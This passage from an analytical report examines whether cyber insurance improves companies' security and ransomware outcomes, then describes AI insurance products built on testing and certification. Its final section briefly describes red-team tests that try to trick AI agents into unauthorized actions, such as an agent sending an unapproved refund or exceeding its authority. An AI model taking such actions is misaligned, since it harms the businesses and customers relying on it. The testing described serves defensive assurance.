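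The more sophisticated schedules also included security. In its schedule, one Californian insurer asked companies whether they had a written security policy and whether they reviewed it at least once a year. Answering yes to both questions multiplied the premium by 0.80 to 0.90, and answering no to both multiplied it by 1.10 to 1.20. On a base premium of $5,000, a company that went from two noes to two yeses would save between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, and it could do so without fixing any of its computers.

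Summaries of the research disagree about how many of the pricing formulas considered information security. Woods and Moore write that 45% did not, while Mauro and Grossman write that only 35% did. By either count, a large share of insurers had no formula for rewarding security.

Many insurers were guessing when they set their prices. One told its regulator that it had set its rates by analysing those of its main competitors, which Romanosky and colleagues paraphrase as "We're using someone else's guess." Others borrowed numbers from different kinds of insurance.

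Ola Sage, who ran a small American company, told a Senate subcommittee in 2015 that her company had spent the year adopting the US government's voluntary cybersecurity framework in full, but its insurance renewal form had nowhere to report this. Its premium rose by 12% because its revenue had grown.

British underwriters did reward security, but imprecisely. Woods interviewed people at nine UK insurers and found that the areas of security underwriters valued didn't match those their forms covered. The Lloyd's underwriters in Woods's article with Moore, probably the same nine, based discounts on their overall impression of a company and couldn't say what any single safeguard was worth. One said that meeting a recognised standard did not earn a "massive discount". Insurers told MacColl and colleagues that Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the British government, was nice to have but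 unlikely to affect the price. The researchers concluded that most of the market had used neither financial rewards nor security obligations to improve customers' security.

It is hard to see how insurers could have priced individual safeguards accurately. Woods notes that in most industries fewer than 0.3% of companies had a recorded incident each year. Even if a product halved that rate, researchers would need more than 8,600 companies in a trial to detect the effect. Insurers can learn from their own claims instead, but they have recorded them in inconsistent formats, and the few that hold most of the data tend to regard it as a competitive advantage. (Lawyers also limit what investigators write down after an attack.)

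The stricter assessments that followed ransomware do not seem to have made premiums reflect companies' security. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen studied contracts sold through one of the largest American brokers between 2019 and 2022, and summarises the results in the Geneva Association's report. Outside firms had scored the companies' security by scanning. Such scores are known to help predict incidents, but they had no meaningful effect on premiums. They also did not predict which companies got cover, though the companies' answers to a questionnaire did. Insurers mainly protected themselves by limiting how much cover they sold, especially to large companies.

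Ning's data come from a single broker, and insurers had some reason to ignore the scores. Smaller insurers often couldn't get them, and the scoring firms sometimes revised a score after an incident, which makes it look more accurate than it was when the underwriter needed it. But a lower coverage limit is a poor substitute for a higher premium. It leaves the company to bear more of a very large loss, which might encourage some care, but it doesn't distinguish a company that improves its security from one that doesn't.

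Better predictions of cyber risk wouldn't necessarily improve security either. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) describes traditional underwriting as still relying largely on industry, size, revenue and security surveys, and tests whether other public information would predict risk better. Some features of a company's customer reviews were significantly related to its cyber risk. An insurer that used them might price more accurately, but it would be encouraging policyholders to treat shoppers better without giving them any new reason to update their servers.

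Woods and Moore doubt that discounts could ever do much to encourage safeguards, because most safeguards cost far more than they take off the premium. They also argue that a safeguard benefits the company more than the insurer, since a policy covers only some of the company's losses, so a sensible company would already have bought any that were worth the money. This second argument seems too strong. The Geneva Association reports that insurers' average payout to small and medium-sized companies was close to 70% of the average cost of an incident. If that is typical, an insured company that pays a flat premium keeps less than a third of the measured savings from a safeguard, and might sensibly skip one that it would have bought without insurance.

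### A minimum condition and a price that rewards improvement

After 2019, insurers mostly added minimum conditions for cover. A company without multi-factor authentication may be refused, but one that goes well beyond the minimum may pay the same premium as one that just meets it.

The retailer and the start-up from the earlier examples each have a 10% chance of losing $1,000,000, and that chance halves for every $34,700 spent on prevention. Without insurance, the retailer fails 5% of the time and the start-up 10%. Suppose an insurer now covers the loss in full at a flat premium, but only for companies that spend at least $20,000 on prevention. If both take the policy, both spend exactly $20,000 and fail 6.7% of the time, which makes the start-up safer but the retailer less safe than before.

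The insurer could raise the minimum to $34,700, and both companies would then fail 5% of the time, the same as under a premium that falls by a dollar for every dollar of expected loss prevented. But this works only because $34,700 happens to be the right amount for a company with $1,000,000 at stake:

| Possible loss | Chance of failure with a $34,700 minimum | Chance of failure if the premium tracks prevention | Prevention if the premium tracks it |
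|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 5% | 10% | $0 |
| $1,000,000 | 5% | 5% | $34,700 |
| $2,000,000 | 5% | 2.5% | $69,300 |

The company with $2,000,000 at stake stops at the minimum, although spending another $34,700 would save it $50,000 in expected losses. The smallest company has to spend $34,700 to save $25,000, and might reasonably go without insurance. If the premium tracks prevention, the insurer doesn't have to know how much prevention is right for each company, but it must measure what each one has done.

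Minimum conditions have an advantage over the discounts that cyber insurers have offered, because a company that fails to meet them loses the whole policy, and perhaps a customer who requires it to be insured. It may therefore be willing to spend much more than any discount would justify. The Geneva Association gives the example of a company that would save $10,000 on its premium by spending $100,000 on security. The discount alone would not justify the spending, but the company would probably go ahead if a $5 million contract depended on having insurance.

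Insurers' conditions probably improve security mainly at companies that had neglected the basics. Two large financial companies told MacColl and colleagues that they already followed best practice, and one said insurance would never change what the company did.

### Whether the security lasts

An insurer usually assesses a company before the policy starts and again at renewal a year later. The company's risk can change soon after the underwriter has priced it, for example if the company moves to cloud computing, a change that came up in the interviews for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*.

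An insurer could write security safeguards into the contract and refuse to pay if the company drops them. Romanosky and colleagues list disregard for computer security among common exclusions. But Woods and Moore say insurers rarely put basic security procedures into contracts, and they could point to only one case of an insurer relying on such terms. In that case, Columbia Casualty denied cover to Cottage Health System after a breach because the company had used factory default settings and software without current security patches, despite having told the insurer otherwise. Many people in the industry thought Cottage should have negotiated those terms out of its contract.

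Brokers have a reason to negotiate duties out of a policy. Their commission is usually a percentage of the premium, so they earn more from a broad policy with few duties than from a cheap one with many. Insurers depend on a reputation for paying claims. Several told MacColl and colleagues that they felt unable to refuse claims or turn customers away at renewal, even in cases of negligence, because they faced competition and wanted to keep good relations.

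The threat of refusing to pay is also less effective than it seems. The payment card industry fines companies that lose card data while breaking its security standard. After nearly every large theft, investigators have decided that the company was breaking the standard. Woods and Moore think this has made companies less willing to spend on compliance, because they expect investigators to find some fault anyway. If an insurer searched every claim for a missed update, its customers would likewise expect it to find a fault, and few would keep buying the policy.

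Scanning customers' networks during the policy is more promising. It is closer to monitoring than to a yearly audit, and it lets an insurer find a new weakness and warn the customer before criminals exploit it. In March 2024, for example, insurers told customers about a flaw in Citrix software and how to fix it.

But customers don't have to act on what the scans find. In 2021 MacColl and colleagues found no strong evidence that scans led customers to make changes, and most insurers neither gave discounts to customers who used their preventive services nor penalized those who ignored a weakness the services had found. In a 2024 survey by the insurer QBE, 32.5% of respondents were unaware of any free risk-management services in their policy. Some insurers now reduce the deductible for customers who use the services they recommend. Mauro and Grossman point out that premium discounts, by contrast,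 are available only when a company buys or renews its policy. A company that fixes a serious weakness may therefore have to wait months for a discount.

### Requirements when premiums fall

Cyber premiums have fallen from the peak that followed the ransomware losses, so insurers are again competing for customers. If they behave as they did in the 2010s, they will require less of customers. Mauro and Grossman argue that a strict insurer struggles in such a market because its customers can switch to a more lenient insurer. Coalition, an insurer that combines cover with security services, paid for their research, but their argument agrees with what Woods and Moore heard from the Lloyd's underwriters, many of whom wanted a tighter market so that they could demand more of clients.

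There is little direct evidence so far that insurers have loosened their requirements. In March 2026 the Geneva Association still described insurers as requiring baseline security standards and refusing applicants who fall short. The association represents the industry, though, and a few refusals by Allianz can't show what the average insurer now accepts. The broker Gallagher's *Cyber Security Controls Checklist*, for clients preparing to apply or renew, still lists multi-factor authentication, security updates and backups among the subjects underwriters ask about most.

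Insurers may well keep asking the same security questions while checking the answers less thoroughly. Asking about multi-factor authentication takes almost no effort, and an insurer that dropped the question would look careless after the next wave of claims. Checking that every remote connection uses it, however, takes time and annoys the customer. A comparison of application forms from 2022 and 2026 could therefore show no change even if insurers had become much easier to satisfy.

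Insurers compete to ask applicants the fewest questions, and no single insurer can easily stop this, because it would lose business by being stricter than the rest. MacColl and colleagues recommended that British insurers agree on minimum requirements for small and medium-sized companies, based on the Cyber Essentials controls. The card industry maintains its security standard through a similar joint agreement, but Woods and Moore warn that insurers who did the same would probably break competition law. They suggest that policymakers instead set minimum standards for risk assessment, which would stop insurers from competing in this way.

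## Whether insured companies have fewer or smaller cyber incidents

Insurers' requirements have led companies to buy more security products, but this doesn't prove that insured companies have fewer cyber incidents. Comparing how often insured and uninsured companies suffer attacks is the obvious test, but the result is hard to interpret.

### Who buys insurance and who reports attacks

Insured companies could suffer more attacks than uninsured ones even if insurance had no effect on security, because high-risk companies may be more likely to buy it. Suppose half of all companies are high-risk, with a 10% chance of an attack each year, and half are low-risk, with a 2% chance. If 60% of the high-risk companies but only 30% of the low-risk ones buy insurance, then on average 7.3% of insured companies will be attacked each year, compared with 4.9% of uninsured ones, and insurance would seem to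 raise the risk by half.

There is some evidence that riskier companies buy more cover. Ning's study in the Geneva Association's report, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), found that companies with past incidents or worse security scores were more likely to buy a policy. Companies also tended to plan an application after an incident or a fall in their score.

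Differences in reporting can widen the gap. An insured company has to tell its insurer about an attack to get paid, while an uninsured one may tell nobody. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Dutch businesses report about 40% of ransomware attacks to the police. If researchers learn of 40% of the attacks on uninsured companies in the example and 80% of those on insured ones, the recorded rates are 2.0% and 5.9%. Insured companies then look about three times as likely to suffer an attack, even though insurance has no effect in the example.

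Selection can also work in the other direction, as it seems to with natural disaster insurance. If cautious companies buy more insurance, or insurers turn away careless ones, insured companies could have fewer attacks than uninsured ones even if insurance made them a little less careful.

An attack can also change both a company's security and its insurance. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compares 102 American organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. It counts how many of five security functions, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, each organisation had products for. Between 2018 and 2022, the average rose by 0.9 among the attacked organisations and by 0.4 among the others. The study has no data on insurance, so it can't show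 whether insured organisations responded differently. But if victims also tend to buy insurance afterwards, as Ning's results suggest, a one-time survey would show that insured companies had better security and more past attacks even if insurance had caused neither.

The best way around these problems would be a trial in which researchers offer a subsidised policy to a random half of a group of companies without cyber insurance. They would then compare all the companies that got the offer, including those that turned it down, with all those that didn't, because comparing only those that accepted would bring back the selection problem. They would also have to use the same source on attacks for both groups, perhaps criminals' own lists of victims, rather than insurance claims. Nobody appears to have run such a trial. The next best method is to follow companies before and after they buy insurance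 and compare them with similar companies that never buy it. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, but fails if companies buy insurance because they know their risk is about to rise.

### Evidence on how often attacks happen

The study most critical of cyber insurance uses neither method. In *Ahead of the Breach*, Oyima-Antseleve (2023) concluded that companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed American companies, were using insurance as a substitute for investment in cyber defence. The security scores covered October 2022 to October 2023 and came from SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security from the outside.

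Listed companies don't have to report what they spend on security, so Oyima-Antseleve used overheads and research spending as proxies. These also include much unrelated spending, such as salespeople's pay. Among uninsured companies at the lower end of the spending range, those with worse security scores spent slightly more, which Oyima-Antseleve interprets as an effort to catch up. If insurance replaced this effort, the pattern would be weaker among insured companies, but the estimated difference between the two groups was close to zero and not statistically significant.

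The odds of a breach were about 2.6 times as high for insured companies, after adjusting for size, debt and other characteristics. But the regression has only 547 observations, and the 95% confidence interval runs from just above 1 to about 6.6. Selection and reporting alone also produced a threefold gap in the example above. Oyima-Antseleve accepts that the correlation doesn't prove that insurance causes breaches, but still treats it as a sign of complacency.

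The data have two further problems. The study counts a company as insured if its annual report uses a cybersecurity term within ten words of "insurance", so a company that warned investors its insurance might not cover a cyber attack could count as insured. The breach records that the paper describes end in 2019, three years before the security scores begin, so it is hard to tell which breaches the regression covers. Overall, the study is weak evidence that insurance makes companies less secure.

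Ning's study of the American broker's clients looked for moral hazard more directly and found no evidence that buying insurance worsened a company's security score or made an incident more likely. This is a better test because it separates the companies' risk before they bought insurance from any change afterwards, which matters because riskier companies in the same data bought more cover. But the summary gives no margin of error, so the study might have missed a moderate effect.

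Marsh's *MythBusters*, published in 2026, also looks at what happens after a company buys insurance. Marsh, one of the world's largest insurance brokers, has a financial interest in the answer because it earns money from selling cyber policies. It worked with the University of St. Gallen, where Ning is based, so this study and Ning's may not be fully independent.

The researchers used more than ten years of Marsh's records on clients with revenues under $1 billion. They grouped companies whose ransomware risk had followed similar trends and aligned buyers by the year they first bought cyber insurance. They then compared the buyers' later attack rates with those of companies that never bought it, adjusting for revenue, number of employees, industry, location and year. Buyers and non-buyers had similar attack rates before the purchase, and the researchers found no statistically significant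 difference afterwards.

This is probably the best design of the three. Marsh may have missed more attacks on clients without cyber insurance, which would make the buyers' attack rate seem to rise after the purchase. No rise appeared, which is mildly reassuring. But Marsh goes too far in concluding that buying insurance "does not increase ransomware risk". It published a chart without the estimates or the number of companies. The chart's scale runs from −5% to 15%. If these are percentage points, a small company's risk could double from 0.6% to 1.2% a year and the change would barely be visible.

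### Surveys and insurers' own records

Surveys of insured companies mostly measure spending and opinions. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey by the cyber insurer At-Bay in which more than 70% of respondents considered cyber insurance important or critical and said they had increased their security spending over the past year. The results are consistent with the Sophos and Delinea surveys. But security spending has risen among companies in general, and none of the three surveys counted attacks on a comparable group without insurance.

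Insurers have good records of attacks on their customers but usually know little about anyone else. The report cites a study which found that insured organisations were significantly less likely to make breach-related claims if they regularly tested their plans for responding to an attack. The testing may have helped, or well-run organisations may test more. Because the study only compares insured organisations with each other, it can't show what would have happened to them without insurance.

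Cowbell, which sells cyber policies, reported that ransomware attacks rose by 45% in 2025, while the average ransom payment fell by about 44% between 2022 and 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness*, 2026). The number of attacks would rise if Cowbell gained customers, even if each customer's risk stayed the same. Cowbell credits the lower payments to better negotiation, claims handling and preparation, such as reliable backups. That is plausible, but the average would also fall if criminals turned to smaller companies with less money.

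### A model of effort before and after an attack

Hui, Hui and Yue's *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* offers a theory of how insurance could cause this. In earlier economic models, companies usually pay for prevention and mitigation before they know whether a loss will happen. But after a cyber attack, a company can still do a lot to limit the damage, such as hiring investigators, blocking the intruder, restoring its data and warning customers to cancel their cards.

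In the model, a company first decides how much to spend on prevention. If a breach happens, the company learns how large the loss could be and decides how much to spend on the response. The policy covers all of the response spending but only a share β of the remaining loss, since policies often exclude losses such as reputational damage. The insurer pays a share δ of the covered costs.

An extra dollar spent on the response therefore costs the company only 1 − δ, while a dollar of loss avoided is worth 1 − δβ to it. The company keeps spending until the last dollar reduces the loss by

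(1 − δ) / (1 − δβ)

Without insurance, this equals one dollar. It also equals one dollar if the policy covers all types of loss (β = 1), because the insurer then takes the same share of the benefit as of the cost. But if β is below 1, the insurer takes a larger share of the response's cost than of its benefit, so the company spends more on the response than it would without insurance.

The model's numerical example is loosely based on the 2013 theft of customer data from the retailer Target. The insurer pays 72% of covered costs, and the policy covers 20% of the remaining loss. The company pays 28 cents of each dollar spent on the response and keeps about 86 cents of each dollar of loss avoided, so it keeps spending until the last dollar avoids only 33 cents of loss. The published totals imply these results:

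| | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on prevention | $17.4 million | $6.5 million |
| Chance of a breach | 18% | 52% |
| Average response spending per breach | $47 million | $58 million |
| Remaining loss per breach | $10 million | $3.3 million |
| Expected remaining loss | $1.75 million | $1.71 million |

Breaches become three times as common, but the stronger response reduces the loss from each by two-thirds, so the expected remaining loss falls slightly. Hui, Hui and Yue describe this kind of result as a win for the company, its customers and the insurer. But in their example the insurer would lose money on average, because the premium is about $150,000 and the expected claims are about $22 million. If the insurer charged enough to cover those claims and the company behaved the same way, the company would be about $11 million worse off than without insurance.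 The researchers say the numbers aren't meant to be realistic estimates, and the model's predictions about effort don't depend on the premium as long as it is fixed. Still, the example shows that a smaller loss per breach isn't enough to make the insurance worthwhile.

When Hui, Hui and Yue modelled a risk-averse company whose premium depended on its prevention, insurance reduced prevention in 46% of the cases they calculated. Each case is a combination of assumptions, so this figure doesn't estimate the share of real companies that would reduce prevention. They published detailed results for nine policies, all of which increased prevention. Only three of these left the company better off than having no insurance, and each of the three reduced the chance of a breach by less than two percentage points. The company wouldn't have chosen to buy the policies that made it much safer.

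In the model, insurance also discourages companies from taking steps before an attack to limit its damage, such as planning how to keep the business running. This matches Ehrlich and Becker's result that mitigation and insurance are substitutes. Insurance could therefore lead a company to spend more on experts after an attack but less on the preparation that would make their work easier.

### Whether insured companies recover better

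Ning's and Marsh's studies don't show anything like the tripling of breaches in the example, although they can't rule out a smaller rise. In the basic model, the insurer doesn't respond to prevention at all, but real insurers set conditions, which may have offset some of the moral hazard.

The prediction that insurance pays for a stronger response has better support. Pain and Romanosky report that crisis services, including lawyers, investigators and public relations specialists, account for about 52% of expenses on average. Ransomware insurers interviewed for *Insurance and enterprise* also described how they try to reduce losses after an attack. The article argues that strict underwriting gets in the way of business for both insurers and their customers, which helps explain why insurers would rather limit the damage afterwards.

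It is less clear that this makes incidents smaller. In a poll by the insurance broker Howden, 35% of insured companies said that services before and after an incident improved their ability to respond to attacks, compared with 15% of uninsured companies. The poll measures what companies believe, and some may never have dealt with a serious attack. The insurer Resilience describes a public-sector organisation that avoided paying a ransom and recovered faster with the help of experts the insurer found, but insurers are unlikely to publicise cases in which their experts made things worse.

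Those experts may also not be the best available. Pain and Romanosky say that insurers often choose them more for cost than for competence, and that some response firms put speed ahead of finding out how the attackers got in. A company could then recover quickly but suffer another attack through the same weakness. A proper test would compare how long similar attacks disrupted insured and uninsured companies and what each attack cost in total. Marsh plans to study severity.

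### What insured victims pay in ransom

Ransom payments provide a more direct comparison, though a ransom is only part of the cost of an attack. A company might sensibly pay a large ransom to avoid a month-long closure that would cost it much more.

Tom Meurs, a researcher with the Dutch police, and colleagues studied 481 ransomware attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023. The cases came from the police and a firm that helps victims respond. About 25% of the victims (119) paid. The researchers followed each case in stages, from whether the attackers were willing to negotiate to whether the victim paid, and adjusted for factors such as revenue and the state of the victim's backups.

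They found no evidence that insured victims were more likely to negotiate or to pay. But when attackers offered discounts, insured victims got smaller ones. An earlier analysis, apparently of the same attacks, found that insured victims paid up to 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones, but no more often (University of Twente's *UT maps decision making processes of victims of ransomware*). The two results are consistent, but they are not independent if they come from the same attacks.

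The sample may not be representative, because victims who call the police may differ from those who don't, and only 119 cases show what victims paid. An insured company might also have more valuable data than an uninsured one with the same revenue, and so pay a larger ransom regardless of its policy. The study therefore gives moderate evidence that insurance raises the ransom when a victim pays, and weaker evidence that it has no effect on whether victims pay.

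*How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* draws on interviews with 65 experts, who disagreed about whether insurance makes victims more likely to pay a ransom. Both views are reasonable, because insurance may cover the ransom but may also cover the investigators and repairs that let a company refuse to pay.

Insurance might also affect payment through the experts who advise the victim. According to The Record, the earlier Dutch analysis found that companies working with an outside response firm were the most willing to pay. The later study suggests that negotiation and discounts may explain this. Victims with such a firm were more likely to negotiate and to get a discount, and victims who did either were more likely to pay. After adjusting for both, the study found no significant link between having a response firm and paying.

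Good backups seem to matter more than insurance. Victims with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay. TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance* reports Meurs's finding that victims with a backup were 27 times less likely to pay. This makes the model's prediction about preparation more worrying, because if insurance led companies to neglect their backups, it could do more harm than a good negotiator could undo. Insurers that insist on reliable backups, as many now say they do, may reduce losses more than those that only pay for help afterwards.

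### How a policy changes the attackers' demand

Attackers have a reason to look for a victim's insurance policy because it shows how much the victim can pay. Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, cites research on negotiation transcripts suggesting that the more sophisticated groups search a victim's network for its policy before they demand a ransom. But Perdikakis also shows that a policy can make the victim negotiate harder.

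Suppose a company will lose $1,000,000 if it refuses to pay, and the attackers can earn $200,000 by selling its data instead. If the company has no insurance, they can demand up to $1,000,000. Now suppose it has a policy that pays $1,000,000 if it refuses and $200,000 if it pays. Refusing costs the company nothing, so it won't pay more than $200,000, and attackers who have read the policy have no reason to ask for more. In general, the most the company will pay is

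loss from refusing + insurance for the ransom − insurance for refusing

If the policy instead pays $500,000 towards a ransom and nothing if the company refuses to pay, attackers can demand up to $1,500,000. The effect of insurance on the ransom therefore depends on both what the policy covers and how much it pays.

If attackers can't see the policy, they have to guess how much ransom it covers. High demands then lead insurers to offer more ransom cover, and attackers who expect more cover demand more. In the example, any ransom between $200,000 and $1,000,000 could become normal.

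Ransom insurance can harm uninsured companies that are short of cash. Suppose a company could raise only $400,000. Without an insurance market, attackers who know this will demand $400,000. If companies typically have $700,000 of ransom cover, attackers may demand $700,000, which the company can't pay if it is uninsured. Perdikakis suggests that regulators should cap ransom cover at roughly what companies could pay without it.

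The Dutch evidence fits part of this theory. If companies have plenty of cash, the theory predicts that insured and uninsured victims pay ransoms equally often, which is roughly what happened in the Dutch cases. But it also predicts that uninsured victims pay larger ransoms, whereas in the Dutch cases insured victims did. Uninsured victims may have been short of cash, or insured victims' policies may have covered ransoms more generously than the cost of refusing to pay. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, since the studies recorded whether a victim had ransomware insurance but not the terms of the policy.

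### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

Even a fairly large effect of insurance on the number of attacks would be hard to detect, because any one company is rarely attacked. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.3% of large Dutch companies suffer a ransomware attack each year. A rise of a third, as in the earlier example of the retailer whose discount for prevention was too small, would bring this risk to about 1.7%. Researchers would have to follow about 12,500 insured and 12,500 uninsured companies for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, even if the groups were otherwise identical.

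A trial with subsidised policies would have to be much larger, because some companies would turn down the offer and others would buy insurance without it. If the offer raised the share of companies with insurance from 20% to 50%, researchers would need about 130,000 companies in each group. Ten years of a large broker's records are therefore a more realistic source of evidence, if the broker publishes its estimates and lets other researchers check them.

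The existing studies give little reason to believe that buying cyber insurance doubles a company's risk, but the true effect could still be a rise or fall of a third. An average effect near zero could also result from large effects in opposite directions, as when the same minimum condition made the start-up safer and the retailer less safe. To measure these effects, researchers would have to compare companies whose security was similar before any of them bought a policy. Marsh made a start by grouping its clients by their earlier attack trends, but a company with poor security can go years without an attack.

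Comparing insured with uninsured companies would also miss any effect that insurance has on both. If insurance raises ransoms, crime becomes more profitable, and criminals may attack more companies, whether insured or not. The insurer AXA stopped selling new policies with ransom cover in France in 2021 after officials raised this concern, and an American national security official later called for a ban on such cover. Even a perfect trial within one country would not detect this effect, because both groups would face the same criminals. Researchers would have to measure how attacks changed when a whole country restricted ransom cover, and whether criminals attacked companies in neighbouring countries instead.

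## How testing, certification and cover are sold together for AI

In 1997 a website could get 25% off the first cyber insurance policy by passing an outside audit. Cyber insurers mostly dropped this practice as their market grew, but some AI insurers have revived it. They test or certify an AI system, then offer insurance based on the results. This is bundling, in which one company, or several with commercial ties, supplies both assurance and insurance for the same system.

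The fullest example is AIUC, the start-up where Trout works. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and offered policies covering up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that top-down regulation is "hard to get right" and that AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary promises. He presented insurance as a third way to give companies a reason to be careful.

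### From the AIUC-1 standard to a policy

AIUC writes AIUC-1, the standard its customers have to meet. It has about 50 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Some are technical, such as a filter that keeps an agent from making things up. Others are paperwork, such as a plan for what to do if the agent costs customers a lot of money.

AIUC gives an example that fits the refund agent, in which an agent attempts an unauthorized refund. It appears in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Under AIUC-1, the company would show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its transactions are limited and that the system records each action. The company could also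 choose to have a person approve sensitive actions. A tester would then try to get the agent to take actions it isn't allowed to take. Restricting the tools is prevention, and limiting the transactions is mostly mitigation.

Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes how a company gets certified. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC accredited as an auditor. AIUC first compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps it close any gaps. AIUC then runs the technical tests, and the auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, says the auditor must examine the agent's actual code, configuration and logs.

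| Task | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | AIUC, with advice from security leaders and researchers | Updated every quarter |
| Helping the company close gaps | AIUC | Before certification |
| Technical tests | AIUC | Before certification, then at least every three months |
| Audit | An accredited firm that the company chooses | Every year |
| Issuing the certificate | AIUC | Every year |
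| Arranging the policy | AIUC | Usually every year |
| Paying claims | Outside insurers | After a covered loss |

The certificate lapses if the company skips the quarterly tests, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Critics think AIUC has too many of the roles in testing, certification and cover, but its testing schedule is stricter than what most cyber insurers require. Still, an AI agent can change a lot between quarterly tests. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board lists a new model version, new instructions and new tools among the changes that should prompt a reassessment, and a vendor could make all three the day after a test.

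The company that builds the agent pays for certification. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kvist agreed that it costs five to six figures a year. (The host, Nathan Labenz, has invested in AIUC.) Kvist also said that up to 25% of certain kinds of attack succeed in the first round of testing, and that this rate often falls by 90% after the company adds safeguards. If so, the process fixes faults, which many audits don't. But AIUC both advised on the fixes and measured the improvement. Labenz mentioned a recent paper in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they attacked, so the drop may partly reflect safeguards tailored to AIUC's test attacks.

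### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, announced on 11 February 2026 that it was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents had undergone 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category. If an agent passed 417 independent tests without a failure, the testers could be 95% confident that it fails fewer than one such test in 139. ElevenLabs does not say how many tests its agents failed. The tests were also red teaming, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how often the agents fail with ordinary callers.

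The policy covers financial losses from data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that the AI makes up), according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). ElevenLabs' own example of an insurable risk is an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. The announcement omits the premium, limit, deductible and insurer's name, so outsiders can't tell how much of a loss ElevenLabs would still bear or how much its test results lowered its premium.

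Rajiv Dattani, the other AIUC co-founder on the podcast, explained how the test results are supposed to affect the premium. Insurers use the tests to estimate how often failures happen, then estimate what each failure would cost, which they already know how to do for data leaks and lawsuits. A company that misses some of the standard's requirements would pay more.

Tests can measure how often attempts to trick an AI agent succeed, but they can't show how many customers will try. Suppose 25% of attempts to trick the refund agent succeed, each success costs $200, and the agent has a million conversations a year. If one conversation in 10,000 includes an attempt, the expected loss is $5,000 a year. If one in 100 does, it is $500,000. Safeguards that cut the success rate by 90% reduce either figure by 90%, so the tests give an insurer a good idea of the right discount for safeguards but almost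 no idea of the right premium. The insurer could therefore reward prevention sensibly while charging everyone far too much or too little.

Insurers, rather than AIUC, pay the claims. In the podcast, released before the ElevenLabs policy, Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. What the insurers pay AIUC depends on their profit from the policies. In August 2026 Lovable became the first coding-agent platform with an AIUC-1 certificate. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reported that the underwriting came from Lloyd's, the London market where many separate insurers sell cover.

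### Armilla's two products

Armilla, which sold AI evaluations before it sold insurance, works similarly. Lloyd's describes it in *Armilla AI* as a managing general agent and a Lloyd's coverholder, which means insurers in the market have authorized it to write policies for them. Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex as the insurers behind its liability policy. The policy covers legal defence, settlements and third-party claims when an AI system underperforms or allegedly causes damage.

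Armilla's bundle is looser than AIUC's. Armilla evaluates systems itself, but Dawson and Wahl say it also uses other assessors' evidence in its underwriting, including evidence that a company follows ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A company that already has such evidence may not have to pay for all of the same assessment again. However, ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how an organisation governs its AI, so an insurer that gave a discount for it might be rewarding good governance rather than a system that is less likely to fail.

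Armilla's other product is a performance guarantee. The developer promises a customer that its system will meet agreed measures, such as a level of accuracy, and the guarantee pays for the remedy if it doesn't. Chaucer, Greenlight Re and Swiss Re back this product. One of Armilla's customers, MKIII, sells banks a model that helps them make loan decisions. Armilla tested the model's performance, fairness and robustness, and the guarantee pays compensation if accuracy drops below the level Armilla verified.

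A liability policy is triggered by a claim of harm, whereas the guarantee is triggered by measured accuracy, so the customer doesn't have to sue anyone or prove that the developer was careless. Someone has to keep measuring accuracy after the sale, so the product includes monitoring that companies rarely ask for.

Measurement can be noisy, though. Suppose a vendor guarantees that the refund agent answers 99% of questions correctly, and its true accuracy is 99.2%. If the parties check 1,000 conversations, the measured accuracy will fall below 99% by chance about 18% of the time, compared with about 1% if they check 10,000. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, so an agent could stay above 99% even as its few errors became ruinous.

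### A policy without a certificate

In November 2026, the cyber insurer Cowbell announced a standalone AI policy for small and medium-sized American businesses, with sales starting on 1 January 2027. The policy is aimed at losses that fall outside standard policies as AI exclusions spread (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy triggered by an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, leaking data or producing inaccurate output. The policy may cover the cost of investigating the incident, correcting the output and defending claims, as well as money the business can't recover after manipulation, unapproved actions or a failure of its controls. It would probably cover the loss if a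 customer tricked the refund agent into sending money. The business would have to check the policy's wording closely if the agent got the return period wrong.

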